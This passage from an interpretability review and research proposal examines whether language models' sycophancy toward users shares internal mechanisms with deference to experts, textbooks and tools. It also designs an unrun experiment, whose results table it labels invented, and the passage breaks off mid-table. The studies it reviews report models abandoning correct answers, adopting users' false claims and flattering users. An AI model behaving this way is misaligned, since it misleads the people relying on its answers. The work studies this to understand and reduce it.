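None of these studies compared a document with a character, or tested a story character's belief alongside what the model itself accepts. Schouten and colleagues used premises without a source, and Minder and colleagues used texts whose source didn't matter to the task. The roles in Sturgeon and colleagues' study are characters the model plays, not characters whose beliefs it reports. Nguyen and Salim did test attributed beliefs, but only the user's. Xu and colleagues distinguish between what a model should conclude and what Bob thinks is in a box, but test only the former. The closest earlier work probed Noor's beliefs and also recovered what was true in the story, but the story itself supplied that truth.

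The results suggest how a file could influence a model's answers about the world. The model might represent P as the file's content, then use a selection mechanism like the one in Llama to answer from the file instead of from memory. If it also moved P towards "true", its later conclusions would shift too, as they did when Schouten and colleagues changed the activations of a premise. The role-play results show that answering from the file wouldn't automatically move P towards "true", since a model can assert a claim at length and still drop it when challenged.

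But P could also become more credible without any such selection, just because the text mentions it. The readings for rejected picture descriptions point to this possibility. If so, "the file says the cup is green" and "Anna believes the cup is green" would both make a model more likely to treat the cup as green, even if it represented files and beliefs with entirely separate mechanisms. "The file wrongly says the cup is green" might have the same effect. Similar effects on a model's answers are therefore weak evidence that files and beliefs share a pathway, unless the effects disappear when the text mentions the claim but gives the model no reason to accept it.

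## Deference to users and deference to sources: one pathway or several

A false claim from a textbook or from the user can change a model's answer. The two effects may look alike even if different mechanisms produce them. A model might have one mechanism that responds to evidence from any source and another that favours whatever the user seems to believe.

Researchers usually attribute *factual sycophancy*, the endorsement of a user's false claims, to training on human approval, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that this explanation overemphasizes the user. They see factual sycophancy as a failure of *in-context updating*, the broader process by which a model revises its answer in response to information in the prompt, whoever supplies it. On this account, the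 model gives too much weight to a user's unsupported claim, much as it might to someone else's.

Whether an update is a failure depends on the support available when the model answers, not on whether the new answer turns out to be right, since a user's guess can be correct and a good textbook can contain an error. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. They call a response sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards it, and the shift makes the response less faithful to the evidence. A model that changes its answer because of good new evidence does not meet the third condition.

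### The same claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and put them to four frontier models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the wrong option tempting, they chose the one that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, found most plausible. They then varied the source of the claim:

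| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| User | The user believes the answer is B |
| Neutral third party | A friend of the user thought the answer was B |
| Expert | A professor who teaches the subject says B |
| Reference work | A standard textbook gives B |
| Several sources | Two independent experts agree on B |
| Tool | A lookup tool that the model calls returns B |

Models adopted the wrong answer from every kind of source, but far more often when the source seemed credible than when the user simply stated a belief. They also followed an independent source more often when the prompt gave its accuracy as 50% rather than 20%, and more often still at 90%. The lookup tool was particularly influential, but in most models a user's report that a tool had returned the same answer was almost as effective. The apparent quality of the evidence therefore seems to matter more than how it reaches the model.

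In another test, the user and an external source endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt. Shapira and colleagues ran each pair of answers twice, swapping which one the user endorsed, so that neither side always had the more tempting option. When models changed their answer, they adopted the more trustworthy source's answer more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin.

### Answers that the user will never see

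A user who makes a claim also reads the answer, so a model might agree with the claim because training rewarded it for pleasing its readers. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in each condition.

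Models that ignored the instructions would have produced the same result, so Shapira and colleagues asked the models who would receive the response and also gave them a second decision. In one version, choosing "RELAY" earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while "SAFE" earned 0.4 points either way. The better choice depended on who received the response, and the models were able to use that information.

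The result is good evidence against one version of the approval explanation, in which a model agrees only when it expects the user to see the answer. But training could have produced a habit of following statements such as "I believe the answer is B" wherever they occur. That habit would have a social origin but would still operate when the user can't see the answer. The reminder that only correctness counted may also have weakened any social effect in both conditions.

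### Less sycophantic models may just be harder to persuade

A model could do well on a sycophancy test by rarely changing its answer. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that a model initially got wrong and in which the user or a credible source endorsed the correct option. These made up half of the questions, so the following rates combine helpful changes with harmful ones.

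| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also made little use of experts, textbooks and tools. A model that weighed evidence well should defer rarely to users and often to credible sources. The difference between these two rates of deference was only 6 percentage points for Opus 5, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5.

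Confidence could explain the contrast between the models, because a model that is more confident in its answers will resist any claim, whoever makes it. Shapira and colleagues therefore compared each model with itself, before and after trying to reduce its sycophancy with instructions that warned only about the user's claims and, in open models, with steering. The drop in a model's deference to users was closely correlated with the drop in its deference to credible sources (0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for open ones), so warning models about users also made them less responsive to textbooks.

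### Setting 1,000 weights to zero

The correlation could arise without a shared mechanism, since a warning might make a model more cautious in several separate ways. Shapira and colleagues therefore changed the models themselves, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose *weights* are public. Weights are the billions of numbers a model learns in training. Unlike activations, they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Setting some of them to zero is called *pruning*.

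For each model, one set contained 512 examples in which the model gave up a correct answer because of the user. In half of them, the user endorsed a wrong option, and in the other half, they doubted the correct one without naming an alternative. No example mentioned an expert, a reference work or a tool. A second set of 512 examples contained ordinary questions and instructions, which the pruned model should still handle.

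They then estimated what would happen to a response if they removed a single weight *w*. The *loss* ℓ is low when the model considers the response likely and high when it does not:

predicted change in loss = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

The last term, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* increases. Setting *w* to zero changes *w* by −*w*, so multiplying −*w* by the gradient estimates the change in the loss. For example, if *w* is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, the loss is predicted to rise by 0.1, so removing the weight should make the response slightly less likely.

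The *pruning score* of a weight is the average predicted change over the sycophantic examples. Its *preservation score* is the average size of the change over the ordinary examples, whether the change is positive or negative. The selection has three steps:

1. In each matrix of weights, protect the 0.005% with the highest preservation scores.
2. Rank the other weights in each matrix by pruning score.
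3. Set to zero the 1,000 weights with the highest ranks across all matrices.

This removes about one weight in ten million. Each score measures one weight on its own and can miss interactions between weights, but Shapira and colleagues measured the results after removing all 1,000 together.

The table shows how often each model gave in to the user on new questions from the datasets used for selection.

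| What the user does | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the wording from the selection examples | 57.4% → 37.5% | 51.3% → 29.4% |
| Expresses a wish for a particular answer | 57.7% → 38.7% | 73.6% → 36.0% |
| Challenges the model's answer afterwards | 84.7% → 48.6% | 38.1% → 14.8% |
| Gives an argument for a wrong answer | 89.7% → 55.4% | 72.1% → 45.5% |

Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices changed these rates by at most half a percentage point. The targeted pruning left most other abilities intact. Llama's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 84.4% on yes-or-no questions about a passage and from 62.4% to 61.6% on trivia. Qwen lost a little more on some tests. For example, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 67.9% to 64.3%.

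### What happens to claims from credible sources

Shapira and colleagues chose the weights using only users' claims and doubts, but removing those weights also made the models less responsive to experts, reference works and tools. This happened even when the source correctly contradicted a model's wrong answer.

The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of an answer in the direction the claim supported, before and after pruning. Log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the answer. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

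| Claim | Llama, user | Llama, credible source | Qwen, user | Qwen, credible source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the right answer | 5.91 → 2.95 | 6.14 → 2.86 | 19.06 → 13.29 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| Endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 6.49 → 3.88 | 16.37 → 9.42 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Doubts a wrong answer | 1.59 → 1.32 | 1.84 → 1.57 | 11.71 → 7.63 | 17.20 → 11.29 |
| Doubts the right answer | 3.33 → 2.97 | 4.24 → 3.68 | 14.05 → 8.53 | 22.61 → 13.43 |

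In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of endorsing the right answer by 50% for users and 53% for credible sources, but reduced the effect of endorsing a wrong answer by only 35% and 40%. So in this model, pruning weakened useful updates more than bad ones. In Qwen, it weakened the effect of users' endorsements slightly more than that of credible sources' endorsements.

The models differ more clearly in how they respond to doubts that name no alternative. Pruning weakened the effect of these doubts by only 11% to 17% in Llama, compared with 34% to 41% in Qwen, even though half of the selection examples for each model contained them. In Llama, the effects of endorsing an answer and questioning one may therefore depend on partly different weights.

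Shapira and colleagues also checked whether the pruned models could still learn from a prompt. In one task, the models had to work out from a few examples which arbitrary word, such as "foo", stood for a positive film review. Pruning changed accuracy from 90% to 88% in Llama and from 62% to 68% in Qwen. A version with four news topics was less informative because Qwen's original accuracy of 35% was only ten points above chance. Pruning therefore probably did not cause a general failure to use the prompt, but neither task tested whether the models could report what a user or a textbook had claimed.

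### How many of the weights are the same?

To test whether selecting weights separately for each kind of deference yields the same weights, Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection with 512 examples in which only reliable sources made claims or raised doubts. They then counted how many of the new weights were among the 1,000 chosen for sycophancy.

| Second selection | Overlap in Qwen | Overlap in Llama |
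|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy again, with new examples | 69.9% | 84.7% |
| Reliable sources, true and false claims | 30.2% | 38.8% |
| Reliable sources, false claims only | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| Factual recall, no claims in the prompt | 0.7% | 1.0% |

About a third of the weights therefore recur when the selection doesn't involve the user, far more than chance would produce. The first row is the appropriate ceiling, because even two selections for sycophancy don't agree completely. With the last row as the floor, the formula for the transfer score gives 0.43 for Qwen and 0.45 for Llama. So the overlap is substantial, but more than half of the reproducible part of the sycophancy selection is missing from the selection for sources.

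The overlap may be incomplete for non-social reasons. A weight that ranks 900th in one selection and 1,100th in the other does not count towards the overlap, even though it may matter about equally for both. Some weights might also respond to the difference in wording between "I believe" and "a textbook states".

The overlap could also overstate how much the two behaviours share. Both selections used multiple-choice questions in which a sentence endorsed or questioned one of the options, while the factual-recall control had neither options nor claims. Some of the shared weights may just help carry an option named in the prompt through to the answer. The ordinary multiple-choice questions in the preservation set should protect the weights needed to choose an option, but they contain no sentence that singles one out. A sentence that mentions an option without endorsing it, such as "option B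 is the longest", would be a better control.

### Evidence for a separate social component

Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. This is only modest evidence that deference to users has a social component, such as a preference for agreeing with them, and doesn't depend on evidence alone. The third party's claims were second-hand, such as a friend's guess, and the user did not endorse them, so a cautious person might also give them less weight than a direct statement.

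The results on wishes are more striking, because a user's wanting the answer to be B is no evidence for B. Llama gave in to wishes about as often as to the statements used for selection, and Qwen gave in to them more often (73.6% compared with 51.3%).

A system prompt also reduced deference to wishes much more than deference to arguments. It told the models to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether a user's claim was correct. In Llama, the rate of giving in fell from 57.7% to 4.3% for wishes, but only from 89.7% to 79.2% for arguments. In Qwen, it fell from 73.6% to 41.8% for wishes and barely changed for arguments. Pruning, by contrast, reduced both rates by roughly similar proportions in Llama. The models may therefore use the same weights to change an answer in response to either, while another part of the process distinguishes a wish from an argument. The prompt also lowered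 Llama's accuracy on trivia from 62.4% to 37.2%.

The link to in-context updating does not seem to extend to flattery. After pruning, the average rate of overly positive feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems rose from 49.4% to 49.9% in Llama and from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen. The models also validated users who asked for advice about as often as before. This makes sense, because a model can praise a bad poem without revising any belief about the world. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) similarly argues that social sycophancy need not involve a change in the model's underlying judgment. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise each have their own subspace.

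The forms of sycophancy may be more separate in some models than in others. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared conversations in which a model gave in to a false claim with ones in which it gave up a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. They trained linear probes to recognise one kind of sycophancy and tested them on the other. They scored the probes by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

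| Model | Factual probe: factual → opinion | Opinion probe: opinion → factual | Cosine between steering directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 → 0.61 | 0.92 → 0.70 | −0.11 |

The two directions are closely aligned in Gemma and almost perpendicular in Llama. Steering results support this, since a direction from one kind of sycophancy worked well for the other in Gemma but much less well in Llama. Shapira and colleagues found no link with other forms of sycophancy, but Llama-3.1-8B is one of the two models they pruned, so their result might not hold in Gemma.

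### Attention heads that respond to doubt

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, looked for a more localised mechanism. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions about common misconceptions and then replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Linear probes distinguished cases where the model abandoned a correct answer from cases where it kept one. Among the attention heads, only a small group in the middle layers gave accurate probes.

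Steering these heads away from sycophancy reduced the share of correct answers that the models abandoned:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe directions in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Probe directions for whole layers or MLPs gave weaker results, even though some of those probes were very accurate. The heads also had a smaller effect on other question sets. On one set of science questions, steering lowered Gemma's rate only from 52.4% to 51.5%.

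The heads seem somewhat connected to the user's doubt. While the model wrote its second answer, the 32 heads with the most accurate probes focused on the later part of the conversation, including the user's objection and the model's apology. The 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly. But the objection and apology are also the most recent parts of the text, which may partly explain the pattern.

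Genadi and colleagues also compared these heads with a direction for truthfulness. Steering along the truthful direction made the answers more accurate but did not stop the model from abandoning correct ones, and only 32% of the top 32 heads were the same. This suggests that deference isn't just a failure to recognise the truth. A model can also concede politely without giving up the correct answer. In one example, the steered model still apologised and told the user they were right to question it, but gave the correct answer about dinosaurs.

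Only the user expressed doubt in the experiment, so these results do not show that the heads are specific to users. Doubt about the answer from a professor or a reference work might engage the same heads.

### Three modes of agreement

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied why a model agrees. They placed Gemma-2-9B in 948 situations involving social pressure and used system prompts to give it one of three personas, which agreed out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. For each situation, they subtracted the activations under a neutral prompt from those under each persona.

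When a language model had to identify which of the three personas, the baseline or an anti-sycophantic control had produced each of the resulting texts, it was right only 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But linear probes on the activations separated the personas perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

A probe could achieve this by detecting the words of the persona prompt. Jain and colleagues therefore removed those prompts and let the situation suggest a reason for agreeing. Probes trained on these texts still reached 96.7%, so the persona prompt's words don't fully explain the result. But different situations are also described in different words, and a probe can detect a threat of conflict or an offer of praise even if the model doesn't have a separate way of agreeing for each.

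Switching off attention heads revealed much less separation between the three modes. Of the 96 heads in the six layers that Jain and colleagues examined, 26 mattered more for agreement out of warmth than for agreement to seek approval or avoid conflict. No heads were specific to either of the latter two modes, which relied mostly on shared heads. Even switching off the most important warmth heads together removed less than 5% of their layer's effect. All three modes also shared a dominant direction. The study is therefore better evidence for distinct representations of social situations than for distinct circuits of deference, and it covers only one model.

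### How both accounts could be right

The evidence for a shared process and the evidence for separate ones mostly concern different stages and behaviours. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, give a useful picture of the stages. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a science question in three versions. The first had no opinion, the second included a user's wrong opinion, and the third swapped two answer labels, so that the right answer moved from D to B, for example. The model's answer changed in both the second and third versions, but only the change in the second was sycophantic.

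They then copied activations at the last token from the first version into each of the others. This began to restore the original answer at layer 17 in the version with swapped labels and at around layer 12 in the version with the user's opinion. The opinion therefore reaches the end of the prompt several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

A small group of early *opinion heads* carries it there. Probes on these heads recovered the user's wrong answer well but not the correct one, and switching the heads off removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads. The opinion heads do more than copy a letter or a word. Eight of Llama's ten most important early heads stayed the same when the questions had no answer options, when the user proposed a different answer in a second turn, and when the user only described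 an answer (for instance, "the lightest element" instead of "hydrogen").

When the user merely asked whether the model was sure, only four of the ten heads were the same. Several of the others encoded the model's original correct answer and seem to suppress it. This fits Shapira and colleagues' results for Llama, in which pruning weakened the effect of endorsements much more than that of doubts. It also suggests that the heads Genadi and colleagues found using doubts may belong to a different route from the opinion heads.

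Chen and colleagues did not include claims from experts, textbooks or tools. If the opinion heads also carry those claims, they carry claims in general and their name is too narrow. Alternatively, claims from users and textbooks could pass through different heads and meet only at the later heads that retrieve the answer. Either arrangement could produce a partial overlap of weights. Two behaviours could also share a head but depend mainly on different weights within it, since a single head in a model of this size has more than a million weights.

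Most plausibly, models have some common machinery for changing a factual answer, with different inputs for endorsements and doubts, while warmth and flattery depend at least partly on something else. Training on human approval could still explain why this machinery gives so much weight to a user's unsupported claim. The claim that sycophancy is a form of in-context updating is about how a model produces its answer and doesn't settle how the model acquired the tendency.

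### The missing link to characters' beliefs

None of these studies tested the mechanisms that track characters' beliefs, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether those mechanisms are linked to deference. The researchers did not check whether the pruned weights or the opinion heads affect answers about what Anna believes, or whether changing a lookback, a value slot or a router affects deference. So even where the same components support following both users and sources, this does not show that belief tracking causes deference.

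A connection is plausible because when a professor says C and the user believes B, a model that defers to the professor has to use some association between each source and its answer. This is a binding problem, like matching Bob and Carla to their drinks. The opinion heads also pass information to the last token before the model retrieves an answer, much as a pointer does in a lookback. But the direction that selects between the text and the model's memory works in a similar order, and it doesn't depend on anyone holding a belief.

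The model could also respond to a source's credibility without attributing the claim to that source. For example, the word "textbook" near option C might raise the probability of C even if the model never represents C as what the textbook states. Belief tracking and deference could then both depend on an earlier step, such as carrying a named option forward, without either causing the other.

A simple check would be to ask a pruned model which answer the user believes. If it can still report the user's answer but adopts it less often, the pruned weights matter for accepting claims. If it can no longer report the user's answer, the weights help to represent the claim, and the fall in sycophancy is a side effect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would be a good model to test because Steele and colleagues have already found a value slot and routers in it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be less suitable because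 Prakash and colleagues found that it often failed their belief stories.

If disabling a belief router reduced sycophancy, this would show only that the model needs to represent the user's belief to follow it. A model can represent a belief accurately and still reject it. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 can presumably both report that a user believes the answer is B, yet one adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the other 78%, so something besides the ability to track the belief must account for the difference.

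## How to test notes, signs and files directly

A direct test would take the subspaces that control a model's answers about a character's beliefs and apply them, unchanged, to questions about what a document states. Steele and colleagues did this for paintings and hypotheticals. The experiment proposed here extends their method to documents, then checks whether the same subspaces affect how much a model defers to users and files. It has not been run, and all the scores in its outcome table are invented.

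### The texts

In each text, the *holder* of a claim about a cup's colour is a character, a note, a sign or a file. Asserted texts state the claimed colour, while derived texts make the model work it out. Every derived text says that a machine painted the cup blue on Sunday and red on Tuesday.

| Holder | Asserted | Derived |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Anna believes the cup is blue. | Anna keeps track of the cup's colour. She last looked at it on Monday. |
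| Note | The note says the cup is blue. | The note gives the cup's current colour. A printer last updated it on Monday. |
| Sign | The sign says the cup is blue. | The sign gives the cup's current colour. A sensor last updated it on Monday. |
| File | The file says the cup is blue. | The file gives the cup's current colour. A sensor last updated it on Monday. |

The right answer is blue for every holder, although the cup is now red. The documents have to present blue as the cup's *current* colour, because a document that only recorded a past colour would be closer to a photograph than to a false belief. The documents also have no human writer.

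In these derived texts, the wrong colour is always one the cup used to be. In a second derived form, the cup has always been red, and Anna believes, or the note says, that it is the colour of grass. The model has to infer "green", but the cup was never green. If a subspace worked for outdated beliefs and outdated notes but failed on the grass texts, it might be tracking earlier states of the world.

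### Balancing the wording

We can say that Anna believes something, but not that a note does, so a subspace that fails to transfer from Anna to a note might only be sensitive to the verb. The experiment needs a condition in which Anna *says* the cup is blue, which differs from "the note says" only in the holder and from "Anna believes" only in the verb. "According to" provides a further check because it works with all four holders.

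Every text mentions one or two people, who are bystanders in the document texts. The order of the sentences varies, and some derived texts mention Tuesday's paint before Sunday's. The holder's colour matches the real one in half of the texts. In the derived form, making them match only requires moving the last look or update to Wednesday. Each text also has a second version with the claimed and real colours swapped, as *False-Belief Tasks* recommends, so a model can't do well by preferring one colour.

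Two sentence orders, two verbs, two numbers of people and two truth values make 16 combinations. Steele and colleagues used 240 texts per condition for most of their work on mental spaces, which would give 15 texts per combination. Only the 120 false texts are useful for measuring a change of frame, because the holder's colour and the real colour are the same in the true texts. The true texts are still useful for checking accuracy and training probes.

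Before looking inside a model, the researchers should check that it can answer the questions. Steele and colleagues required 80% accuracy for each frame in their texts about a painting of a photograph. The first version failed, so they rewrote the prompt before running the intervention. The same requirement would work here, with accuracy measured separately for each sentence order. Qwen2.5-14B is a good first choice. Steele and colleagues report that it passed the accuracy checks for belief and reality in all five samples of texts, with value-slot scores of 0.89 to 0.96. OLMo-2-7B could be the second model, since it comes from a different family.

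### Training on beliefs and testing on documents

The researchers first take measurements at the colour word. They use DAS to find an eight-dimensional subspace that controls answers about Anna's belief, then test whether it also controls answers about Ben's belief, the note, the sign and the file. They repeat the search using the note and test the resulting subspace on Anna's belief. They run these tests separately for asserted and derived texts, and also find the subspace on one form and test it on the other.

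Testing on Ben's belief shows how much transfer remains when the character's name changes. To measure the effect of wording as well, the test could include belief stories whose wording differs from that of Anna's story as much as the note texts do.

The researchers next take measurements at the last token of the question, where the routers select a frame. The texts used to train DAS for this step should contain only Anna's colour and the real colour. If they also contained the note's colour, DAS would have to separate Anna from the note, and could find a subspace that does so even if the model normally uses one subspace for both. The researchers then test the subspace on texts that contain only the note's colour and the real colour.

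Researchers should run this test with two kinds of source text, one about another note and one about another character's belief. If copying from the belief text makes the model answer from the note, the subspace encodes the two frames in nearly the same way. If only copying from the note text works, the subspace can select either frame but encodes them differently. A single transfer score would not distinguish these two results.

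Finally, the researchers apply the same subspaces to texts in which the colour Anna believes, the colour the note states and the real colour all differ. This shows whether the belief router selects the colour Anna believes or only moves the model away from the real one. The source text describes a bowl of a fourth colour, so a colour copied from it can't be mistaken for a change of frame.

### Comparing the lookbacks

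The transfer score could be high even if the model retrieves the two colours in different ways. To check, the researchers can repeat the swaps that Prakash and colleagues used for Bob and Carla, replacing the characters with a receipt and a label, and compare the layers in which each swap works.

Researchers can then test whether the same attention heads retrieve both what characters believe and what documents state. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and a label says a cup contains coffee. The researchers first identify the lookback heads using stories that contain characters but no documents. They then ask the model what Bob believes is in the bottle, but replace those heads' queries at the last token with their queries from a question about what the label says is in the cup. If attention moves to "coffee" and the answer changes to match, heads found using characters can also retrieve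 what a document states. If nothing changes, the model probably uses other heads to retrieve what the label says. Replacing queries is more precise than replacing all the activations at the last token, which contain much more than a pointer.

### Removing the belief router

The swaps can show that a subspace is able to control answers about the note, but not that the model needs it. The researchers therefore remove the belief router from ordinary runs and ask what the note says. With R as the matrix of the router's directions and m as the average activation at that token, the new activations are:

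h_new = h − RRᵀ(h − m)

The researchers remove a router by replacing its part of the activations with that part's average value, which keeps the activations closer to normal than setting it to zero would. As a control, they do the same to random subspaces of the same size. They then remove the document router and ask about Anna.

If removing the dimensions makes the model answer incorrectly about Anna but not about the note, the model doesn't need those dimensions to answer about the note. If it gets both wrong but still answers correctly about reality and unrelated topics, it may use the router for both.

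Both kinds of answer might also survive the ablation. *Refit the Probe* (2026) is subtitled "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test", and the same caution applies to ablating a subspace, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. In that case, the researchers should search for a new router in the remaining dimensions and remove that too.

### What each hypothesis predicts

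The table gives one invented set of results for each hypothesis. All rows except the last are transfer scores.

| Test (invented results) | One mechanism for all frames | A mechanism specific to minds | Shared storage, separate selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour word, Anna to Ben | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Colour word, Anna to note | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Colour word, note to Anna | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
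| Question, Anna to Ben | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Question, Anna to note | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Question, note to Anna | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Correct answers about the note without the belief router | 4% | 93% | 94% |

The results for Ben are high in every column, as they would have to be for the other rows to mean much.

The middle column seems unlikely, because believed and real colours already share a value slot in the models tested so far. The scores at the question are harder to predict and interpret. A low score there could mean that the model has one router for minds and another for documents, or that it has a separate router for every frame. The sign and the file can help distinguish these possibilities. If a router trained on the note scores 0.85 on the file and 0.05 on Anna, the model routes documents and minds separately. If it scores about 0.05 on both, the division between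 routers doesn't depend on whether a frame involves a mind.

Real scores will probably be less tidy, so the researchers should set their thresholds in advance. They could use the two that Steele and colleagues chose for their studies, counting 0.7 or more as shared and less than 0.3 as separate. They also need enough texts to estimate the score precisely. With a ceiling of 1.00 and a floor of 0.30, a score of 0.70 corresponds to a flip rate of 79%. Even if the ceiling and floor are known exactly, the 95% margin of error on that score is about 0.12 with 96 test texts and about 0.06 with 400. The true uncertainty is larger because texts built from the same few patterns are not independent.

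### Control tasks for probes

Probes would help to find the layers where a model distinguishes Anna's colour from the note's. But a probe can succeed by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. In a *control task*, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only learn them by memorising which word has which label. They then compare the two accuracies:

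selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In the cup experiment, the control could assign "belief" or "document" to each object at random. For example, every text about a cup might count as a belief and every text about a bowl as a document. If a probe is 97% accurate on the real labels and 94% accurate on the control, its selectivity is only three percentage points and, as Barez and colleagues explain, the probe may be relying on spurious features. The real result would be much more convincing if accuracy on the control were 55%.

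Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech with similar accuracy to small neural networks and were more selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure that does not require tuning the probe to make it selective. For this experiment, linear probes and control tasks should be enough.

However, this control only works if the test texts reuse objects from the training texts. A probe can't predict the random label of an object it wasn't trained on, so with new objects its control accuracy would be near chance however much it had memorised.

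It also misses shortcuts based on position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem by shuffling the real labels among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning. A probe trained on these shuffled labels can still learn that some positions have more positive labels than others, but nothing specific to an individual activation. All 50 of the paper's real probes did better than this control, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B. In the cup texts, the researchers could shuffle the "belief" and "document" labels among colour words in the same sentence position.

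### Subspaces that fit too easily

A subspace search can produce the desired answers without finding anything the model uses, and control tasks do not protect against this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, flexible mappings perfectly matched a simple algorithm for tracking who gives something to whom, even in Pythia models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the match must have come from the mapping itself.

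In the same study, the success of linear mappings like those in DAS followed the model's own progress during training more closely. But these mappings sometimes produced the right answer more often than the model did, so they may also have learned part of the task.

The researchers should therefore run the whole transfer test on a copy of the model with random weights. This control matters most at the colour word. "Blue" enters the network as the same list of numbers whether it follows "Anna believes" or "the note says", so a subspace might transfer between the two even in an untrained network. If the random copy scored 0.60 and the trained model 0.90, only the difference could reflect something the model had learned about beliefs and documents.

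The test texts should also use names and objects that don't appear in the training texts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the flexible mapping stopped working when the two sets of texts had no names in common. New colours would be a further test, since a subspace may control only the answers used to find it.

### What the input words reveal on their own

A probe may also recover information that is obvious from the words in the prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found this problem in tests of whether models can report on their own internal states.

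In one of these tests, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues give a model a false claim that conflicts with what it learned in training, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They measure how strongly the model represents each answer internally and sort the results into three groups. The model then has to predict the group from examples in its prompt, so this looks like a test of self-knowledge.

Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on this task using only the *embeddings* of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent the words before the first layer, so they contain no information about the rest of the prompt or the model's later processing.

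| Answer whose strength is predicted | Llama-3-70B: model / probe | Gemma-3-27B: model / probe |
|---|---|---|
| Learned in training | 46% / 50% | 48% / 57% |
| Claimed in the prompt | 54% / 55% | 42% / 50% |

The probes did at least as well as the models. Singh and colleagues suggest that they may rely on simple properties such as how common a name is. The models might still have some access to their internal states, but they don't need it to do well on the test.

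A probe that separates beliefs from documents has the same weakness, since it could just detect "believes" or "note". The researchers can prevent this by comparing two texts with exactly the same words:

- Today Anna believes the cup is blue. Today the note says the cup is green.
- Today the note says the cup is blue. Today Anna believes the cup is green.

The probe has to determine whether "blue" belongs to Anna or to the note. A probe that sees only the average embedding of each text can only perform at chance, because the averages are identical. Both texts start with "Today" because otherwise one would open with "Anna" and the other with "The". Many models use a different token for a word at the start of a text than for the same word after a space, and the probe could tell the texts apart from that alone. The researchers also need to reverse the order of the sentences in half of the pairs,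 so that "blue" isn't always in the first sentence.

### Deference to a user and to a file

The last part of the experiment tests whether these routers affect what a model accepts. It needs an instruction-tuned model, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and factual multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly on its own. The researchers then add a false claim from a user ("I believe the answer is B") or from a file ("The file gives the answer as B"). The file should arrive as a tool result, because the model could treat a file from the user as the user's own view.

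The false option should be plausible, and the file and the user should be about equally persuasive at first. Otherwise, the file's influence might fall more only because it started higher. Stating how accurate the file is, as Shapira and colleagues did for their sources, could bring its influence close to the user's.

The researchers then remove the belief router, the document router, both, or random subspaces of the same size. After each removal, they ask the model which answer is correct, which the user believes and which the file gives. They record how often the model adopts the false answer and how far its log-odds move, since a weaker effect may not change the final choice. They also include questions that the model gets wrong and the source gets right, because pruning weakened useful corrections along with sycophancy.

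| Result after removal | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
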